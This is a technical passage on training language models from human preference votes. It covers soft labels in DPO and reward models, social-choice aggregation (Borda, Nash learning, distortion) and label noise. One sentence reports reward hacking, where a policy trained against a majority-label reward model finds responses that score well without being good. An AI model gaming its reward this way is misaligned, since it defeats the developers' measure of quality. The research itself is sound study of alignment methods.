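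He et al. instead had language models rate how large and how certain the difference was in each of 59,960 pairs, and used the ratings to set each pair's β between 0.03 and 0.3. This raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate for two of four models, compared with DPO using a single tuned β.

### Training on the votes one at a time

A developer could skip aggregation and enter the five votes on the split pair as five separate rows, three with the first response as the winner and two with the second. Under ordinary DPO, the pushes from these rows add up to

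3β(1 − σ(βm)) − 2βσ(βm) = 5β(0.6 − σ(βm)).

If three of five voters prefer one response, ordinary DPO on the five separate votes gives five times the gradient of conservative DPO on a single row with a label of 0.6. In the same way, N votes on a pair are equivalent to one row labeled with the vote share and given a weight of N. Ordinary DPO on raw votes is therefore already soft-label training, except that pairs with more votes count for more. Weighting each vote's row by 1/N makes all pairs count equally.

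Reducing the votes to a majority label changes the outcome. The push becomes β(1 − σ(βm)), and there is no longer a stopping point at 4.1.

Training on a single vote per pair has the same effect, on average, as training on every vote as a separate row. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes an experiment that drew one of MultiPref's four votes at random for each pair, to imitate typical data collection. Each row has a hard label, but a model that treats similar pairs alike will still predict a probability near the share of the population that prefers each response.

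The equivalence doesn't hold for GDPO. If the five votes are separate rows, each label is 1, so GDPO becomes ordinary DPO and stops at 4.1. If the developer averages the votes before training, GDPO has no stopping point.

*BalancedDPO* (2025) defends majority labels by arguing that opposing votes produce gradients that cancel, which can stall training. Its votes come from automatic quality metrics, not people. On the split pair, the votes partly cancel, leaving a gradient one fifth as large as a unanimous vote would give. The smaller gradient is appropriate if people really are divided. If one response is simply correct and two annotators missed it, the cancellation wastes information, but the posterior probability of correctness could then serve as the label.

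Another option is to draw votes at random, as described earlier. In DPO, the push from each drawn vote then varies around the soft label's push with variance β²p(1 − p), which is largest for evenly split pairs and zero for unanimous ones.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also tried cycling through the recorded votes in a shuffled order. With ten votes per image, this gave a log loss of 0.537, compared with 0.579 for training on the vote shares.

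Redrawing the labels more often lowered the log loss a good deal. The loss was 0.503 when each image got a newly drawn label on every pass through the data, 0.546 when each drawn label was kept for five passes, and 0.669 when it was kept for 50.

That is a reason for caution in preference training, because those classifiers trained for 200 passes over the data and preference training often makes only one. In a single pass, a sampled label uses only one of the votes on each pair. Training on the vote share is safer in that case because it uses all of them.

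### Soft labels in a reward model

The same cross-entropy works for a reward model, with the score gap in place of βm:

−p log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − p) log σ(r(B) − r(A)).

With a soft label p, reward model training stops when the gap between the two responses' rewards reaches log(p/(1 − p)). Reinforcement learning would ideally turn this into a margin equal to the gap divided by β, which is also where conservative DPO stops. In theory, then, a soft label leads to the same margin by either training route.

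*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) replaces cross-entropy with the squared difference between the vote share and the predicted probability. Both losses are minimized when the prediction equals the vote share, but squared error has a much smaller gradient when the model is confidently wrong. If the label is 0.6 and the model predicts 0.99, the gradient with respect to the reward gap is 0.39 for cross-entropy and 0.008 for squared error.

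A fraction can be the wrong target when the question has a definite answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports on models that judge individual steps in a solution. To label a step, the researchers had a model complete the solution eight times from that point, then converted the results into either a fraction (a soft label) or a 0 or 1 (a hard label). The two kinds of label performed about equally on the raw data, but hard labels did substantially better after the researchers filtered out unreliable examples. They argue that a step is either right or wrong, so giving a correct step a label below 1 adds noise.

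### Two papers with opposite results

Two papers from 2024 tested conservative DPO with a separate label for each pair, and they disagree about whether it improves on ordinary DPO.

It was often worse in the GDPO experiments, most clearly on Plasma Plan. This dataset contains everyday tasks, such as seeing a movie, and the model writes a list of steps for each. The figures are win rates in percent against plans by two stronger models.

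| Training method | Against PaLM 2-L | Against GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 47.7 | 24.5 |
| Conservative DPO | 76.0 | 35.7 |
| DPO | 83.2 | 66.2 |
| GDPO | 85.5 | 72.4 |

The order was the same with two open Gemma models. Conservative DPO did especially badly on a version of the dataset without labels of 0.8 or more, scoring 68.6 percent against PaLM 2-L, compared with 84.8 for DPO.

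Conservative DPO wasn't always behind DPO, though. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, its result against PaLM 2-L was within half a point of DPO's. In a variant that used the summarization dataset's original response pairs, where most labels were close to 0.5 or above 0.95, it beat DPO by 65.8 to 63.0 percent, measured against the dataset's preferred summaries. When one model was trained on helpfulness and harmlessness data together, conservative DPO beat DPO on both.

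Cho and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. Their method, Vote-based Preference Optimization, uses the conservative DPO loss with smoothed Reddit vote shares as the labels. They also tested two versions that give every pair the same label. The figures are win rates against the model before preference training, on 805 general prompts.

| Training method | Pythia 2.8B | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 7B, corrected for length |
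| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 55.9 | 32.7 | 24.2 |
| Conservative DPO, every label 0.9 | 51.6 | 35.0 | 25.0 |
| Conservative DPO, every label 0.7 | 49.6 | 52.1 | 45.2 |
| Conservative DPO, labels from votes | 57.1 | 55.4 | 49.6 |

With Pythia, the vote-based labels beat DPO by about one point, which is less than the reported error of about 1.5 points. The gain is large with LLaMA, where DPO did badly. The judge preferred the DPO model's responses to those from before preference training only 32.7 percent of the time. In the examples that Cho and colleagues print, the DPO model rambles instead of answering.

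Most of LLaMA's improvement didn't require the votes. Giving every pair a label of 0.7, which stops the margin at 8.5, recovered 19 of the 23 points between DPO and the vote-based version. The votes added another three points, or four after correcting for length. The results with IPO, which already has a stopping point, fit this pattern. Vote-based labels changed IPO's win rate on the general prompts by less than a quarter of a point for either model, and on Reddit prompts by about one point for LLaMA and four for Pythia.

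The vote-based labels seem to have shifted the model toward responses that won by a large margin, as intended. In the Reddit data, these responses were longer on average than those that won by a small margin, and the vote-based methods produced longer responses than their hard-label counterparts. In UltraFeedback, a dataset with scores from GPT-4, the clear winners were shorter, and vote-based DPO wrote responses half as long as ordinary DPO's.

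The two papers differ in nearly every part of their design.

| | GDPO experiments | Vote-based experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soft labels | Probabilities from PaLM 2-L | Reddit scores, or GPT-4 scores |
| Models trained | PaLM 2-XS, Gemma 2B and 7B | Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B |
| β for DPO and conservative DPO | 0.1, or 0.5 for summarization | 0.1 |
| Judge | PaLM 2-L | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Correction for length | No | Yes |

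AI labels alone do not explain the disagreement. Cho and colleagues also trained Pythia on UltraFeedback, turning each GPT-4 score into an imaginary vote count of 2 raised to that score. The vote-based loss beat DPO 57.4 to 50.1 percent on prompts from the dataset. On the general prompts, it won 56.9 to 53.9 percent before correcting for length and lost 56.6 to 58.1 percent after.

The judge is a more serious concern in the GDPO experiments. PaLM 2-L labeled the training pairs, wrote many of the responses in them, judged the trained models and supplied half of the comparison responses. A method that follows PaLM 2-L's preferences more aggressively will therefore look better, whether or not people would prefer its responses. On a sample of plans, PaLM 2-L's choices agreed with human choices 81 percent of the time.

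Plan length may also have affected the win rates. For the task of gathering dirty laundry, the printed plan from conservative DPO has three steps, DPO's has six and GDPO's has seven. The judge's criteria included completeness and informativeness, which could favor longer plans. A couple of printed examples are too few to establish this, but the win rates aren't corrected for length, so they don't rule it out.

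### The objective-mismatch explanation

The GDPO paper attributes conservative DPO's poor results to an "objective mismatch", arguing that the method is good at predicting preferences but that this isn't the same as writing good text. On Plasma Plan, conservative DPO did predict the AI labels best on average. DPO was 94 percent accurate on plans like those in its training data, but only 62 percent accurate when one of the plans came from GPT-4.

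A policy can predict winners well and still write poorly, because a prediction is correct whenever the margin has the right sign, but what the policy writes depends on the margin's size. A policy with a tiny positive margin on every pair would predict every label correctly and write almost exactly as the reference policy does.

The paper illustrates the mismatch with a simple bandit problem in which the policy picks one of 100 actions. The true reward rises linearly across the actions, while the training data cluster around the 20th and the 70th. Conservative DPO learns the preference probabilities accurately, but its policy is still most likely to pick a low-reward action, because so much of the data is there. DPO and GDPO move the policy toward high-reward actions. The language model experiments always generated the most probable next token, so a model that gave the highest probability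 to a poor token could produce seriously worse text.

The policy from conservative DPO is close to optimal for the problem as posed. The paper constructs it by multiplying the data distribution by exp(r), which gives the best policy for the standard objective at β = 1. If that policy stays too close to the data, then β, which sets the penalty for moving away from the data, is too large. Suppose the reference policy is nine times as likely to write the worse of two responses as the better one, and the soft label for the better one is 0.8. With that label, an ideal policy still favors the worse response by 9 to 4 at β = 1, but favors the better one by 16 to 9 at β = 0.5.

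DPO's advantage in the bandit problem also depends on how the hard labels are chosen. If the label is always the more likely winner, DPO exaggerates the reward gaps, much as lowering β would. If the labels were random draws with probability p, DPO and conservative DPO would have the same optimum, for the reason given earlier about separate votes.

The same problem can arise in a language model at β = 0.1. Two responses of a hundred words can easily differ in log-probability by 10 under the reference policy. If the worse one starts with that advantage, the stopping margin of 4.1 for a label of 0.6 leaves it several hundred times as likely as the better one. Lowering β to 0.03 would raise that margin to 13.5, enough to make the better response more likely. The mismatch is therefore a risk, but tuning β might remove it.

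The GDPO paper doesn't report that test. It shows results for β from 0.1 to 0.5 only for DPO and GDPO, and DPO did best at 0.1, the lowest value in the range. Conservative DPO used 0.1 on Plasma Plan without a comparable search, while GDPO used its own best value of 0.3.

These settings also change the size of each method's gradient at the start of training. For a pair with a label of 0.8, the gradient is initially scaled by 0.03 in conservative DPO, 0.05 in DPO and 0.09 in GDPO. The win rates on Plasma Plan follow the same order, with conservative DPO lowest. Optimizers often rescale gradients, so the actual steps may have differed less, but conservative DPO may have scored lowest simply because training changed the model too little.

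Differences in β can't explain all of GDPO's lead, because all three methods used β = 0.5 for summarization and GDPO still scored highest. It scored 19.3 percent against PaLM 2-L, compared with 17.2 for conservative DPO and 16.9 for DPO. But with 1,000 prompts and one training run per method, a lead of about two points is suggestive at best.

The results suggest that soft labels with a stopping point mainly restrain training. In the LLaMA experiments, DPO had moved the policy too far, so restraint helped a great deal. On Plasma Plan, DPO was still improving the model, and conservative DPO lost some of that improvement.

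The win rate itself also favors methods that push the policy further toward the preferred responses. A judge that slightly prefers one style will reward a policy for using that style every time, even if a label of 0.6 meant that 40 percent of people wanted the other style. In the GDPO experiments, the labels came from the probabilities that PaLM 2-L assigned to naming each response as the better one, averaged over both orders of presentation, so 0.6 didn't represent a share of people. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists this method among several ways to get soft labels from an AI judge, along with repeating the question and averaging the answers. All of these methods measure the judge's own uncertainty, which may not match the division of opinion among people.

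### Later evidence from human votes

The GDPO paper left training on human votes to future work. Later studies have used human votes, but most don't isolate the effect of the loss. For example, RGPO and RE-PO both improved on DPO using labels from MultiPref's human annotators, but both also estimate annotator reliability, so their gains can't be credited to soft labels alone.

The clearest comparison comes from Fang and colleagues, who trained the same reward model separately on vote shares and on majority labels. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on MultiPref and HelpSteer3, a newer dataset that also has several human judgments per pair. PPE-P, like RewardBench, is a separate set of test comparisons. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

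| Training data and labels | RewardBench accuracy (%) | PPE-P accuracy (%) | PPE-P Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiPref, vote shares | 71.7 | 59.3 | 0.236 |
| MultiPref, majority | 75.9 | 57.1 | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3, vote shares | 79.4 | 60.9 | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3, majority | 77.7 | 60.3 | 0.285 |

Vote shares gave better probabilities on PPE-P in both cases, but their effect on accuracy was mixed. On MultiPref, they lowered accuracy by four points on RewardBench and raised it by two on PPE-P. This is roughly what the formulas predict. A majority label and a vote share usually favor the same response, and differ mainly in how large a gap they train the model to put between the two responses. Fang and colleagues confirmed that the gaps were smaller with vote shares.

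Fang and colleagues then used the reward models trained on MultiPref to guide a 1-billion-parameter policy, and judged the results with a larger reward model. When the policy generated several responses and the reward model picked the best, reward models trained on the two kinds of label performed similarly, unsurprisingly, since the choice depends only on the order of the scores. During reinforcement learning, the policy trained with the majority-label reward model soon got worse. They attribute this to reward hacking, in which a policy finds responses that score well without being good.

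Here too, vote shares may help partly by shrinking the score gaps, which keeps the policy closer to where it started. Halving every gap, for example, has the same effect on the ideal policy as doubling β. Rescaling the two reward models to the same average gap, or tuning β separately for each, would show how much of the benefit comes from information about which pairs divided people.

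## What the model learns when annotators truly disagree

If every annotator voted sincerely and a developer could collect unlimited votes on every pair, careless labels and small panels would no longer matter, but people might still want different things. A single policy has to serve all of them, and the training method determines how it weighs their preferences, even if the developer never considered how to weigh them.

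### Why one set of scores can't fit everyone

Suppose half of a population scores responses A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0, and the other half has no preference. Each person chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model. Someone in the first half prefers A to B with probability 0.88, B to C with probability 0.88 and A to C with probability 0.98. For someone in the other half, each probability is 0.5. Averaging the two halves gives population probabilities of 0.69, 0.69 and 0.74.

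In a Bradley-Terry model, score gaps add, so odds multiply. If the odds are 2.2 to 1 for A over B and again for B over C, they must be about 5 to 1 for A over C, or 83 percent. But only 74 percent of the population prefers A to C, so no single set of scores reproduces all three results. Soft labels don't solve this, because the model cannot fit the vote shares themselves.

### Training ranks responses by Borda count

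When the scores can't match every vote share, they match an average called the Borda count. The Borda count of a response y is the probability that a random person prefers y to a response z drawn at random from the dataset. Reward-model training ranks responses exactly by Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

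The proof is short. With unlimited data, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score r(y) is proportional to

average over z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y preferred to z)].

At the minimum this is zero, so

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Borda count of y.

The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. DPO uses β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) in place of r(y). It therefore gives the largest proportional increase in probability to the response with the highest Borda count.

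The proof assumes that every response can have its own score. A response that everyone prefers to another then always ranks above it. Real reward models use the same parameters for all responses, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that sharing them can break even this basic guarantee. A reward model that is linear in fixed features can rank a response below one that every annotator considers worse.

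### A summary that few people want most

Shirali and colleagues illustrate the effect of Borda ranking with three equally large groups of readers, who score summaries of different lengths.

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strongly prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Mildly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average score but the highest Borda count. It wins 5 percent of votes against the long summary in the first group and 73 percent in each of the other two, an average of 50.3 percent. It has the same average against the short summary, and the short and long summaries tie. The logistic function flattens for large score gaps, so two groups' preferences of 1 point slightly outweigh one group's preference of 3 points.

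With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that writes all three summaries equally often, DPO would write the medium summary 36 percent of the time and each of the others 32 percent. A policy that maximized the average score minus the KL penalty would write the short and long summaries 49 percent of the time each. Shirali and colleagues call this problem "mediocrity promotion", but in this example DPO favors the medium summary only slightly. Its main failure is not learning that most of these readers have strong preferences.

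Majority labels promote the medium summary much more strongly. With a large enough panel, the medium summary wins both of its majority votes, and ordinary DPO on those labels keeps pushing the model toward writing only that summary. Halpern and colleagues note that majority labels replace the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win.

A single Bradley-Terry model with scores of 0.013 for medium and 0 for the others also reproduces every vote share in this example. A good fit is therefore not evidence that annotators agree.

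### The ranking depends on the dataset

Because the Borda count is an average over the responses in the dataset, changing how often one response appears can reverse the ranking of two others. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, half the population scores responses A, B and C at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half scores them at 3, 9 and 4. The average scores are 5 for B, 4.5 for A and 4 for C.

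B beats A with 50.2 percent of their direct votes. A beats C with 57.5 percent, and B beats C with 52.0 percent. If C rarely appears in the dataset, the votes between A and B decide the ranking, and B comes first. The more often C appears, the more A's larger lead over C counts. When A and B are equally common, A overtakes B once C makes up about 3.7 percent of the sampled responses. This happens without any change in annotators' preferences, and collecting more votes in the same proportions would not put B back in first place.

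Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They treated the answer options as responses and estimated scores for each political group from its answers. Changing how often each option is sampled could alter the Borda ranking on 306 questions, or 20 percent, and the top option on 136. On half of the 306, shifting less than 23 percent of the sampling probability was enough to alter the ranking. Participants never compared options in pairs, so these figures depend on the model that turned answers into scores.

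Language models make uneven sampling likely because they often generate the same answer in many different wordings. If C has ten paraphrases in the dataset, it counts ten times in every other answer's Borda count. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbors. This remedy requires a measure of distance between responses, so the developer has to decide which differences in wording matter.

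### Is a compromise such a bad result?

A developer who can offer only one model may want a compromise. The Borda count favors responses that do reasonably well against many alternatives, and ranks a response lower if one camp loves it and another rejects it. In the summary example, the policy that maximizes the average score gives readers with a strong preference their least favorite length about half the time, while a medium summary is never their least favorite.

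The compromise a model learns between disagreeing annotators depends on the mix of responses sampled for the dataset, which developers rarely choose with fairness in mind. This seems a more serious problem than the usual criticism, that compromise rewards bland responses over distinctive ones.

Shirali and colleagues argue for the average score instead. Adding a constant to all of one person's scores leaves that person's choices unchanged, so it should not change the combined ranking either. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's scores have this property. This rules out, for example, maximizing the score of the worst-off group. They regard equal weights as the natural choice but accept that this is a social decision.

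Using the average score to measure how much people would benefit assumes that they choose more consistently when they care more, and the votes don't show whether this is true. In a Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 4 between two responses' scores means only that a person picks the higher-scoring one 98 percent of the time, and someone can be that consistent about a trivial matter.

### What anonymous votes leave out

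Even a developer who wants to maximize the average score can't learn that average from anonymous votes. If everyone is indifferent between A and B, the vote is 50–50 and the average gap is zero. The vote is also 50–50 if a quarter of people prefer A by 5 points and the rest prefer B by 0.68, but then the average favors A by 0.74. If A and B are swapped in that second population, the vote stays the same but the average favors B. Shirali and colleagues prove that this ambiguity exists for any continuous model of choice once there are at least two types of people, so using a different loss on the same data can't remove it.

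Two labels from the same person provide some of the missing information. If everyone is asked twice, 25 percent of the indifferent population picks A both times, compared with 33 percent of the population with the strongly committed quarter. The excess over 25 percent is the variance across people in the probability of choosing A.

Shirali and colleagues use this variance to correct DPO. Ordinary DPO treats the vote share as σ(g), where g is the average score gap. Their version uses

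σ(g) + (α/2) × σ″(g) × V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function, V is the variance of people's gaps and α sets the strength of the correction. A separate model, trained on pairs of labels from the same person, provides an estimate of V. Annotators don't have to repeat the same question, because this model can generalize across prompts. An anonymous annotator code is therefore enough to make existing data usable.

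The theory suggests α = 1, but larger values worked better in the paper's simulations. The summary example suggests why, since at α = 1 the correction still leaves medium ahead, and short and long overtake it only when α exceeds about 2.4. The correction also can't distinguish a committed quarter that prefers A from one that prefers B, because both populations give the same rate of repeated choices. But Halpern and colleagues report that in models with additional structure, two comparisons per annotator, collected over many pairs, can reveal the full distribution of preferences.

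Labels from every type of person solve the problem completely, at a high cost in data. If n equally common types each vote once on a pair, the odds that a unanimous vote favors A are the product of the types' individual odds:

e^(gap₁) × e^(gap₂) × … = e^(n × average gap).

Unanimous votes are therefore enough to recover the average gap exactly. Shirali and colleagues drop every pair on which the types disagree and train on the rest with the ordinary DPO loss, multiplying the margin by n.

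In the summary example, the three groups agree on short versus medium only 9 percent of the time. When they do agree, they choose short 73 percent of the time, which correctly gives a gap of one third of a point. They agree on short versus long less than 2 percent of the time. Agreement generally becomes rarer as the number of groups grows.

Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of annotator, any loss of this direct kind that recovers the right policy must ignore every pair on which annotators disagree. The alternative is to fit a reward model for each type and relabel the data using the models' average scores. This uses every vote but requires training and storing several models.

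Researchers tested the unanimous-vote method by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, relabeled by three simulated annotator types that cared only about length. Agreement with the average score rose from 67.4 to 71.7 percent for DPO and from 89.6 to 93.9 percent for reward models. To get unanimous labels, the researchers redrew the simulated votes on each pair until all three types agreed. Real annotators would not keep changing their votes until they agreed, so the experiment leaves out the method's main drawback.

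### Nash learning from human feedback

Another approach avoids scores altogether. Nash learning from human feedback works directly with the probability that people prefer one response to another. It extends these probabilities to whole policies, so that P(π preferred to π′) is the chance that a random person prefers a response from π to one from π′. The method looks for the policy with the best worst case:

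maximize over π the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′).

This is a symmetric game between two policies. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium policy, which no other policy beats more than half the time. In practice, a developer trains the policy against responses from its own earlier versions, usually with a KL penalty.

Nash learning differs most clearly from score-based training when majorities form a cycle. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A reward model gives all three the same score, so training leaves the reference policy unchanged. Without a KL penalty, Nash learning leads to a policy that produces each response a third of the time, whatever the reference policy was.

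If one response beats every other by a majority, a model trained with Nash learning and no penalty produces only that response. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, it would choose B no matter how often C appeared in the dataset, provided the developer knew each pair's vote share. But in the summary example, it would always produce the medium summary because of a 50.3 percent majority. Nash learning still uses only vote shares, so it doesn't account for how strongly people feel either.

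### How much average utility can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much this missing information can reduce average utility. They assume each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method learns, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 2 means the learned policy may achieve only half the highest possible average utility.

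In this model of annotator choice, a person with utilities u prefers x to y with probability σ(κ × (u(x) − u(y))), where κ is the sharpness of human choice. When κ is larger, people more reliably pick the response with higher utility. Gölz and colleagues write κ as β, but it describes annotators and is unrelated to the KL coefficient, which is also often written β.

They prove that when each person provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

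(κ/2) × (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ)).

The proof places one valuable response among many ordinary ones. Take κ = 5, and suppose about a fifth of people assign utility 1 to the valuable response and 0 to every other response. The rest assign 0 to the valuable response and 0.1 to every other. Every comparison then splits 50–50, so no method can find the valuable response except by luck. Yet its average utility is about 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

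Nash learning matches this limit exactly. The reason is that the logistic curve lies below a straight-line bound:

P(x preferred to y) − 1/2 ≤ κ × (u(x)/4 − ℓ × u(y)), where ℓ = (σ(κ) − 1/2)/κ.

The bound is linear in the utilities, so it also holds for averages over people and policies. By definition, the Nash policy wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average utility. The bound's left side is then at least zero, so the best policy's average utility is at most 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash policy's, which equals the limit above. The proof for reward-based training without a KL limit uses the straight-line bounds twice, so its guarantee is the square of this factor.

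| Sharpness κ | Chance of picking the better response at a utility gap of 0.2 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for reward-based training, no KL limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 73% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 88% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The true distortion of reward-based training may be lower than the values in the last column. Gölz and colleagues show that for large κ it is at least about κ, twice the figure for Nash learning. The guarantees get worse as people choose more consistently, because it is harder to infer from consistent votes how much people care.

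A KL limit does not weaken the Nash guarantee, but it can make reward-based training far worse. Suppose κ = 5, and 97 percent of people give responses A, B and C utilities of 0.2, 0 and 1, while the other 3 percent give them 0, 1 and 0. Almost all the comparisons in the dataset involve C, but the reference policy almost never writes C and the KL limit keeps it rare, so training mainly affects the choice between A and B. A has more than six times B's average utility and wins 71 percent of direct votes. Against C, however, B wins slightly more often than A does (3.6 percent versus 3.2 percent), because the 3 percent almost always choose B over C. A reward model trained almost entirely on comparisons with C therefore ranks B higher. In examples of this kind, the loss grows exponentially with κ, and it can be unlimited if the dataset pairs responses unfavorably.

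In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) trace this exponential loss to the mismatch between the compared responses and the reference policy. When the compared responses come from the reference policy, the distortion of reward-based training with clipped rewards grows only in proportion to κ, as it does for Nash learning, though possibly with a larger constant. With a mismatch, some loss is unavoidable, but they describe it as moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. These results are more reassuring for developers who collect comparisons of their own model's responses than for anyone who trains on a public dataset of text from other models or from Reddit.

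These results are for the worst possible population, so they don't predict a typical loss. In the summary example, always writing the medium summary gives a distortion of 1.33, below the limit of 2.07 for that population's sharpness. The theory also assumes that utilities are comparable between people and that everyone has the same κ. A careless annotator with strong preferences would violate the second assumption.

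### Giving each preference its share

If 51 percent of people prefer one response and 49 percent the other, reward-based training and Nash learning without a KL penalty both produce a model that always gives the first. A two-point shift in opinion would make it always give the second. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose that the model give each response roughly in proportion to the share of people who like it best, rather than maximize an average.

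Pairwise votes put an upper limit on the share of annotators whose favorite is a given response y, though they don't determine the exact share. These annotators vote for y in every comparison, so their share can't exceed y's lowest vote share against any other response. Kim and colleagues call this cap u(y) and set the policy's probabilities in proportion to it. With two responses, the caps are the vote shares, and the policy reproduces them exactly. With more than two, each response's probability is at least the share of annotators whose favorite it is, divided by the sum of the caps.

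The policies below follow from the votes in the summary example, with a reference policy that writes all three lengths equally often.

| Method | Short (%) | Medium (%) | Long (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximizing the average score, β = 0.1 | 49 | 2 | 49 |
| DPO on individual votes, β = 0.1 | 32 | 36 | 32 |
| DPO on majority labels, trained to the limit | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Nash learning, no KL penalty | 0 | 100 | 0 |
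| Proportional policy | 33 | 34 | 33 |

The proportional policy comes close to the actual shares of one third each. This is partly luck, because the caps assume that people never vote against their favorite, but these readers sometimes do.

Making a policy more proportional makes its choices less popular overall. Kim and colleagues tested their method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The fully proportional policy beat a random choice of film 60 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for a reward-trained policy. But the reward-trained policy never recommended some people's favorites, while the proportional policy gave every favorite at least 49 percent of its fair share. An extra parameter moves the policy gradually between the two.

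The benefit was smaller for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on general instructions, with GPT-4.1 simulating groups that preferred different styles. The worst-served group received 50 percent of its rightful share, compared with 38 percent under DPO. For groups that differed in expertise, the figures were 14 and 13 percent. Proportional output suits questions of taste, but not questions with a correct answer.

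*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* preserves disagreement by training a collection of reward functions instead of one. For each pair of responses, the fraction of reward functions that prefer a given response should match the fraction of annotators who do. A modest collection can be enough in principle, since 25 reward functions that each copied a random person would match the population's vote shares as closely as a panel of 25 random people would. A developer can then train a policy on each reward function and show users several answers, or pick one policy at random for each conversation. The method doesn't need annotator identities, but without them many different collections can match the same vote shares, so the reward functions needn't correspond to real groups of people.

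### Different policies for different groups

The limits on average utility apply when everyone gets the same policy. Chatbots often have some information about their users from saved settings or earlier conversations, and can answer different people differently. If groups don't overlap, a developer can run Nash learning separately for each. But one user may be young, an expert and a parent. Training a separate policy for every combination of K groups could require up to 2^K policies, each with little data.

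*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) offers a solution. Its algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), keeps one policy and one weight for each group. A user gets a weighted mixture of the policies of all the groups they belong to. During training, each user provides one comparison, which updates the policy and weight of each of those groups. The final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds of training.

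With enough data, every group provably gets the same distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole, measured against the best single policy for that group. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, though covering a small group requires proportionally more users overall. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite response and the KL limit allows the policy to always produce it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

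Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups based on traits such as age and coffee expertise. They used each person's ratings to simulate one comparison. They also tested it on six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", which a Claude model had rated while playing 16 different personas. The table gives the average distortion for the worst-served group.

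| Method | Coffees | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance for every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Serving one of the coffees at random was better for the worst-off group than Nash learning, which raised average satisfaction at some groups' expense. Choosing among the answers at random did badly, partly because two of the six were factually wrong.

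The theory doesn't account for these good results. In the main tests, the simulated voters always chose the option they had rated higher, which makes κ infinite and the guarantee empty. GLHF kept its advantage over Nash learning at κ = 4, but the guarantee also needs far more data than the coffee study had. For a group containing half the respondents, the error term at 95 percent confidence is about 1.2, which exceeds 1, the largest possible difference between winning and losing probabilities. The researchers also chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at a sample of the ratings, so groups picked without that knowledge might benefit less. Both tests used a short, fixed list of options, whereas a language model would have to learn each group's preferences over text it has never seen.

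## How an error in a label changes the trained model

A soft label should reflect sincere disagreement among annotators, but a misclick changes the label, and therefore the training loss, in the same way. Suppose four of five annotators prefer the first response in a pair, but one of the four clicks the wrong button. The first response's vote share falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Under conservative DPO with β = 0.1, this lowers the log-ratio margin at which training stops from 13.9 to 4.1, so training multiplies the policy's odds of writing the first response rather than the second by 58 instead of about a million.

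Most single errors don't change a majority label. If the correct vote is 4–1 and one vote for the first response is recorded for the second, the first response still wins 3–2 and the label stays at 1. If the correct vote is 3–2, the same error gives the second response the majority and changes the label from 1 to 0, which is the largest possible change.

### Random flips weaken a preference

Let p be the share of people who prefer the first response, and suppose that every vote has the same probability ε of ending up in the data as its opposite. A recorded vote for the first response then comes either from someone who prefers it and whose vote is intact, or from someone who prefers the second and whose vote has flipped. The probability of such a vote is

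p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = p + (1 − 2p)ε.

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO, given unlimited data with some labels flipped, learns the preference probability in the flipped data. If the true probability that people prefer a response is p = 0.8 and a fraction ε = 0.2 of labels are flipped at random, DPO learns 0.68. At β = 0.1, this reduces the target margin from 13.9 to 7.5, and the factor by which training multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the other from about a million to about 1,900. The policy still moves toward the right response, but less than it would with correct labels.

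Subtracting one half from the formula gives (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2), so flips shrink the label's distance from one half by a fixed factor, 0.6 in this example. They cannot reverse a preference unless ε exceeds one half. The margin also shrinks, but by a factor that varies with p.

| True preference p | Label after flips (ε = 0.2) | Target margin without flips (β = 0.1) | Target margin with flips (β = 0.1) |
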